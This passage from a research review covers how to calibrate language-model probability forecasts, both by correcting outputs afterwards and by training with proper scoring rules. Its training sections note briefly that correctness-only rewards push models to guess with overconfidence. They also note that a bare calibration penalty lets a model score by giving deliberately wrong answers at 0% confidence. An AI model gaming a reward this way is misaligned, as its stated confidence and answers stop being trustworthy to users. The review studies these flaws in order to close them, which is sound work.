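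On sets of three or more exclusive options, the squared error of the sums fell by 5%. Many of these sets probably had totals above 1, like the three options at 0.40, so lowering the small probabilities brought some totals closer to 1.

Neither study tested why the Brier score improved in one case and worsened in the other. The most likely reason is that Alur and colleagues scaled an average of ten runs, while Yuan and colleagues scaled a single run. Yuan and colleagues call the scaled forecast an ensemble mean in one passage, but its score before scaling was 0.1517, which matches a single run. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417.

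Scaling the estimate from a single run enlarges its random error along with its information. Suppose an event has a 78% chance of happening, and each run gives either 55% or 85%, equally often. Scaling turns these into 59% and 95%, which worsens the expected Brier score of a single run by 0.005. The average of many runs is 70%, and scaling turns that into 81%, which improves the expected score by 0.005. Yuan and colleagues had ten runs of every question, so they could test this explanation by scaling the averages, but they report no such result.

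The models differ too, and GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3. The prompt is an unlikely cause, because it warned GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging and made scaling more useful. The balance between market and dataset questions doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since dataset questions made up about 85% of the earlier test and counted for half the score in the later one. But the individual questions were different, and the earlier system apparently saw market prices, which GPT-5.1 did not.

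The later result does not show that GPT-5.1 was overconfident. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, scaling them by √3 would worsen the Brier score by about 0.007, nearly three times the loss that Yuan and colleagues found. GPT-5.1 may have been slightly underconfident, in which case a smaller constant would have helped. A graph of its stated probabilities against outcomes would show whether it was, but the paper doesn't include one.

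### Adjusting related forecasts together

Yuan and colleagues used scaling only as a comparison for their own method, which corrects related forecasts jointly. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and, in another conversation, a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts contradict each other, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Projection would set both to 45%, which treats them as equally trustworthy, but the reasoning behind each forecast might show that one rests on better evidence.

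Their method has three steps.

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original one: its opposite, its exclusive alternatives where there are any, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. With the original, this makes about seven questions on average.
2. GPT-5.1 researches each question separately and gives a probability with its reasons.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all of the group's questions, probabilities and reasons, and gives a new probability for each question. The researchers take it from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no".

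They trained the smaller model on about a year of earlier ForecastBench questions, giving roughly equal weight to accuracy on the original questions, coherence within each group, and closeness to GPT-5.1's own forecasts. The table gives changes relative to a single GPT-5.1 forecast, so negative numbers are improvements. "Errors in sums" covers opposites and exclusive options, and "errors in order" covers the chains of events.

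| Correction | Brier score | Errors in sums | Errors in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint adjustment by the trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Scaling by √3 | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to obey every rule | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Joint adjustment lowered the Brier score to 0.1375. The advantage over averaging ten runs could be due to chance (p = 0.21), but the improvement in coherence was much larger and clearly real. GPT-5.1 made every group perfectly coherent when the prompt listed the rules, but its forecasts got worse. It saw the original probabilities without the reasoning behind them.

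The accuracy of the unadjusted forecasts also depended on whether a question was asked in its original form or as its opposite. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites, although both concern the same events. After joint adjustment, the scores were 0.138 and 0.141.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time.

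| Version of the method | Brier score | Errors in sums | Errors in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for incoherence in training | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Probabilities without reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

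The gain in accuracy depended mainly on the reasoning. The related questions added little, since a model trained on ten lines of reasoning about the same question was about as accurate. Training without the penalty for incoherence also made no clear difference to accuracy. So making the forecasts coherent did not improve their accuracy much here, but it did not reduce it either, which matters to users who must act on several related forecasts.

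A person or another model must first identify how the questions are related, and the method handles only three kinds of relation. Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time kept them from applying it to large numbers of related forecasts. It is therefore untested on sets of dozens or hundreds of probabilities.

### Learning a correction from past questions

Dai and colleagues trained a small model, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, to correct another model's forecasts. The calibrator takes the question and the original probability, and returns a distribution over possible values of the event's probability. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its width shows the calibrator's uncertainty about that forecast.

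A calibrator can't learn how wide its probability distribution should be from outcomes alone. Beta distributions with parameters (3, 2) and (30, 20) both have a mean of 0.6, so they predict a single yes/no outcome equally well, even though their standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.07. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus, or of a question's market prices over time on Polymarket. They used a mixture of five Beta distributions rather than one, which can represent a crowd divided into groups with different views.

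The calibrator lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and its ECE from 0.104 to 0.027. Most of the Brier score improvement doesn't require a trained model, since Platt scaling and isotonic regression both reached 0.129. (The version of Platt scaling used here multiplies the probability itself instead of its log-odds.) But the calibrator also improved the AUROC slightly, from 0.723 to 0.742, which neither formula can do. It can rank events differently because it takes the question as input.

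Simple corrections did so well partly because only 17% of the events happened. Giving every question a probability of 17% would have scored 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141, better than Claude's original forecasts. A correction can therefore gain a lot just by adjusting for how rarely the events happen. The human forecasters and markets scored 0.061, far better than any correction.

This lesson doesn't apply to questions with a different balance. Dai and colleagues applied the corrections, without refitting them, to 3,208 questions from another market, Kalshi. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B.

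| Forecast on Kalshi questions | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Both formulas made calibration worse. As fitted, they probably lowered forecasts too much, because events in the new set seem to have been less one-sided. The calibrator still helped, even though most of its training questions were about politics and more than half of the Kalshi questions were about finance.

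Alur and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. The average of ten runs scored 0.1140 before correction. Platt scaling brought the score to 0.1071 when they fitted it to other questions from the same benchmark, and to 0.1104 when they fitted it to an older benchmark. Isotonic regression, which fits a more flexible curve, scored 0.1097 and 0.1134, so it gave almost no improvement when fitted to the older benchmark. The fixed constant, which they did not fit to any outcomes, scored 0.1076. It failed on GPT-5.1, though these results had made it look like the safer choice.

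If a user's questions come from several sources, one compromise is to give each source its own offset. Murphy adds a term δₛ for source s to Platt scaling:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b + δₛ.

ForecastBench takes questions from nine sources, and Murphy found that a model could be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from the database DBnomics, which are about data such as temperatures. A single a and b can't correct both, so each source gets its own offset. The fitting procedure adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared offsets to keep a source with few questions from getting an extreme one.

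The gains were small. Ordinary Platt scaling raised Kimi K2.5's score on the index 100 × (1 − √Brier score) by 0.7 points when the prompt included market prices and by 1.5 points when it did not. With source offsets, the gains were 1.0 and 1.8 points. The extra 0.3 points correspond to about 0.002 in the Brier score. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, recalibration brought no clear overall gain. Murphy tested each forecast with a rule fitted to all the others. Those could include forecasts of the same quantity for a different date, so even these gains may be overstated.

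The corrections differ widely in what they require.

| Correction | Past outcomes used | Extra work for each new question |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling by √3 | None | None |
| Average of ten runs | None | Nine more runs |
| Platt scaling with source offsets (Murphy) | 791 | None |
| Platt scaling or isotonic regression (Dai and colleagues) | 1,917 | None |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 7,824, plus human forecasts | One run of a small model |
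| Joint adjustment | About a year of ForecastBench questions | About six related questions to write and forecast, then the trained model |

With thousands of outcomes, the two classic recalibration methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, perform almost equally well. When Tiwari and colleagues recalibrated the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods, they scored 0.07573 with Platt scaling and 0.07556 with isotonic regression.

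They also simulated real use, in which a forecaster can learn only from questions that have already resolved. Their system leaves the existing forecast unchanged until it has 150 outcomes. It then combines the forecasts using a blend of two sets of weights, one fitted to all sources together and one fitted to the question's own source. The second set's share of the blend is n/(n + 50), where n is the number of past outcomes from that source, so its share is a sixth after 10 outcomes and half after 50. The system starts recalibrating the combined forecast only after a further 150 of its own forecasts have resolved.

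This protects a user against a new source with little history, but not against a new version of the model. The new version may no longer need the old correction, as with Jev's multiple-choice answers. A company that sees ten outcomes a week needs 15 weeks to collect 150 new ones, and its supplier may have released another version by then.

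## Training models to state calibrated probabilities

A correction fitted to one version of a model may not work for the next, so some researchers try to train models to state better probabilities in the first place. The usual way of training reasoning models encourages overconfidence, which these researchers have to counteract.

### Why rewarding correct answers encourages overconfidence

Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Usually, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model does best by always guessing. Its stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't reward it for admitting that it guessed. Benchmarks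 have the same flaw. Of the influential ones reviewed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), only one gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and only a minimal amount.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during this kind of training. The model's accuracy improved, but its mean confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

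The damage to calibration may show only on unfamiliar tasks. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. On new HotpotQA questions, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both cases, the ECE after training equals the share of wrong answers, so the model was probably stating about 100% almost every time. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B in their September 2026 study of reasoning models. Training on mathematics lowered the model's ECE on mathematics from 0.344 to 0.315 but raised it on other subjects from 0.469 to 0.515.

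### How a proper scoring rule changes the incentive

Suppose a model estimates that its answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, and training deducts the Brier score from its reward. By the formula given earlier, the expected penalty for stating p is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest when the model states its own estimate. The expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. If training instead deducted the absolute difference between p and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the model would learn to round 70% up to 100%.

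A calibration penalty alone leaves a loophole, because a model can avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues close it by keeping the reward for correctness:

reward = c − (p − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. An answer with chance q of being right, honestly stated, earns q − q(1 − q) = q² on average. Since q² rises with q, the model should give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance. A 10% guess earns 0.01 if the model admits that it is a guess, and −0.8 if the model states 100%.

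With the logarithmic score, a model could again earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An answer with an honestly stated 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% would earn zero. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other proper scoring rules only if the penalty is bounded.

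### Training answers and confidence together

In the main experiment, the model reasoned about each HotpotQA question, answered it, analysed its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 training questions and removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of them, so that the model often lacked the information it needed.

| Training on HotpotQA | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other sets: correct | Six other sets: ECE | Six other sets: AUROC |
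|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration term barely reduced accuracy. It nearly eliminated the ECE on familiar questions, although part of this may come from the model learning to notice missing paragraphs, a cue that is absent from other tasks. On the other sets, the ECE was 0.21, which is half that of the untrained model but still large. Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere.

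The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers told the model trained with this reward to skip the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they added the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The researchers also checked whether the model's confidence in competing answers was consistent. They sampled several replies to each question, averaged the confidence stated for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 1, although the training had scored one answer at a time. On unfamiliar questions they exceeded 1, but by less than after correctness-only training. Any training that lowers confidence would also lower these totals,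 so these results are weak evidence that the model had learned to weigh one answer against another.

### Training confidence alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids the loophole by rewarding only the model's confidence, which it states as a whole number from 0 to 10 after answering the question. Training treats the answer as fixed, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse one. A limit keeps the penalty finite when the stated confidence is 0 or 10.

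Training Llama-3-8B on the trivia set TriviaQA lowered its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Measuring agreement between sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.821 but an ECE of 0.113. The method also helped three models from the Qwen and Gemma families, but their ECEs remained between 0.09 and 0.15.

Results on new tasks were mixed. Training on trivia lowered the model's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, the ECE did not improve (0.282 before training and 0.293 after), but the AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639.

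### Several answers in one reply

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also used questions with several correct answers, from the QAMPARI dataset. The model listed its answers to each question, about 3.4 on average, and gave a confidence for each one. The table compares this with giving a single answer.

| Training | Test | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One answer | 0.588 | 0.579 |
| None | Several answers | 0.532 | 0.605 |
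| One answer | One answer | 0.154 | 0.724 |
| One answer | Several answers | 0.178 | 0.662 |
| Several answers | Several answers | 0.106 | 0.727 |

Before training, the model was no worse calibrated when it gave several answers than when it gave one. After training on single answers, its ECE was slightly higher with several answers, possibly by chance, but its AUROC was clearly lower. Training on several answers eliminated this drop in AUROC. Elsewhere the paper gives an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.695 for the last row, without explaining the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of confidence values, because a model that has to list more answers also has to include less obvious ones.

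*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one reply, with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the three confidences. The paper compared this model's top answer with that of a model trained to give one answer and one confidence.

| Task | Correct, one answer | Correct, top of three | ECE, one answer | ECE, top of three |
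|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 55% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Programming | 27% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 17% | 19% | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Stating more numbers therefore had no consistent effect. On programming, accuracy rose by 21 points and the ECE fell by 16, so calibration improved because the programs got better, not because the model became less confident. On HotpotQA, calibration became much worse because the model tended to make its three confidence values sum to 1. One of the three answers was right in fewer than 30% of cases, so calibrated values would have summed to less than 0.3 on average. The distribution format described earlier avoids this problem by including "none of the above". Training also improved results in that format on olympiad problems.

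Training did not correct these inflated totals, even though the Brier term penalized them. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the model exploring too few alternatives.

### Confidence habits that limit training

Wang and colleagues argue that the same difficulty affects training on single confidence values. Before training, three reasoning models stated one of a few high confidence values for most answers. They stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost never writes "30%" receives little feedback showing when 30% would have scored better.

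The effect follows from the mathematics of the update. If the model states value i with probability πᵢ, the push towards that value is

πᵢ × (expected reward for value i − average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states either 95% or 30%. If it states 30% half the time, the training push towards 30% is 0.106. If it states 30% one time in a hundred, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker, even though 30% is better than 95% by the same amount in both cases.

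After training with the reward from Damani and colleagues, Qwen3-8B still tended to state a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The training still raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82, so this tendency slows learning but does not prevent it.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence stated in each reply with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right replies get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. Across the 50 replies, the targets still average 0.6. The researchers then select equal numbers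 of examples for each target value, so that the model practises stating every level of confidence. It learns to state confidence from both right and wrong replies, but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

They trained on mathematics and tested on eight mathematics sets and eight sets on other subjects.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
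|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reward of Damani and colleagues | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then that reward | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| Method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.699 |
| CalibSFT, then that method | 0.143 | 0.189 | 0.739 |

CalibSFT alone lowered the ECE on mathematics about as much as the first reward, but it made the model worse at ranking its answers on other subjects. Combining the two stages worked best. Three other reinforcement learning methods also improved when CalibSFT came first. Even then, all five methods had ECEs between 0.17 and 0.19 on other subjects, so a user with a new kind of task would still need to check the model's probabilities.

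*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes CREDO, a method that takes the model's confidence during training from a readout that training can adjust directly, rather than from a number the model writes. A written number is sampled like any other text, which adds random variation to the training signal. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on mathematics and programming.

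### Training for consistency across answers

All these methods score each reply separately, so a model can contradict itself between replies without any direct penalty. In *Position* (2026), Pres, Li and colleagues propose scoring sets of related answers together. A developer would choose a function that measures how consistent the answers are and add it to the ordinary training objective. The function could, for example, measure whether a model's stated confidence in its answer to a question matches how often it gets that question right. The ordinary objective is still needed because a model could satisfy many consistency rules with useless answers, such as giving 50% to every claim and to its opposite.

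The group that proposed this framework has not tested it on sets of linked probabilities. Its nearest experiment is about self-description. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins with different biases, then rewarded it for stating biases that predicted its own flips of 40 of the coins. On ten coins left out of the reward stage, the R² between the stated biases and the model's flips (1 is a perfect match) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Each stated probability concerned one coin, so the experiment did not test whether related probabilities are consistent with each other.

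Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained on linked probabilities, but only in pairs. Each pair was either a claim and its negation, or the same claim asked as a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question. For a claim and its negation, the training penalized half the amount by which the sum of their token probabilities differed from 1. For the same claim in two formats, it penalized half the difference between the two probabilities.

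In the first experiment, two of four runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B produced coherent probabilities that no longer tracked the truth. The failures included assigning 50% to every claim and assigning extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but factually wrong. Dragonevskiy then added a Brier term for claims whose truth was known and did ten more runs. The typical penalty for negation pairs fell from 0.237 before training to 0.0015, whereas training on facts alone raised it to 0.282. Accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% after training on facts alone, and eight of the ten runs met the preset standard for stability.

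The improvement carried over to sets of three claims that the training had not included, such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". But in one of four runs with a version of the model about five times as large, the probabilities again stopped reflecting which claims were true. That larger model also gave probabilities near 0% or 100% to most claims before this training. Such answers can be almost perfectly coherent yet badly calibrated, so a low incoherence score alone would not show that the training had worked.

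LawZero, a nonprofit research organization, plans to train a system called Scientist AI to give consistent probabilities. According to Potash, the training objective would penalize inconsistent probabilities across many statements, including statements about things nobody has directly observed that might explain the data. Current frontier models are not trained this way.
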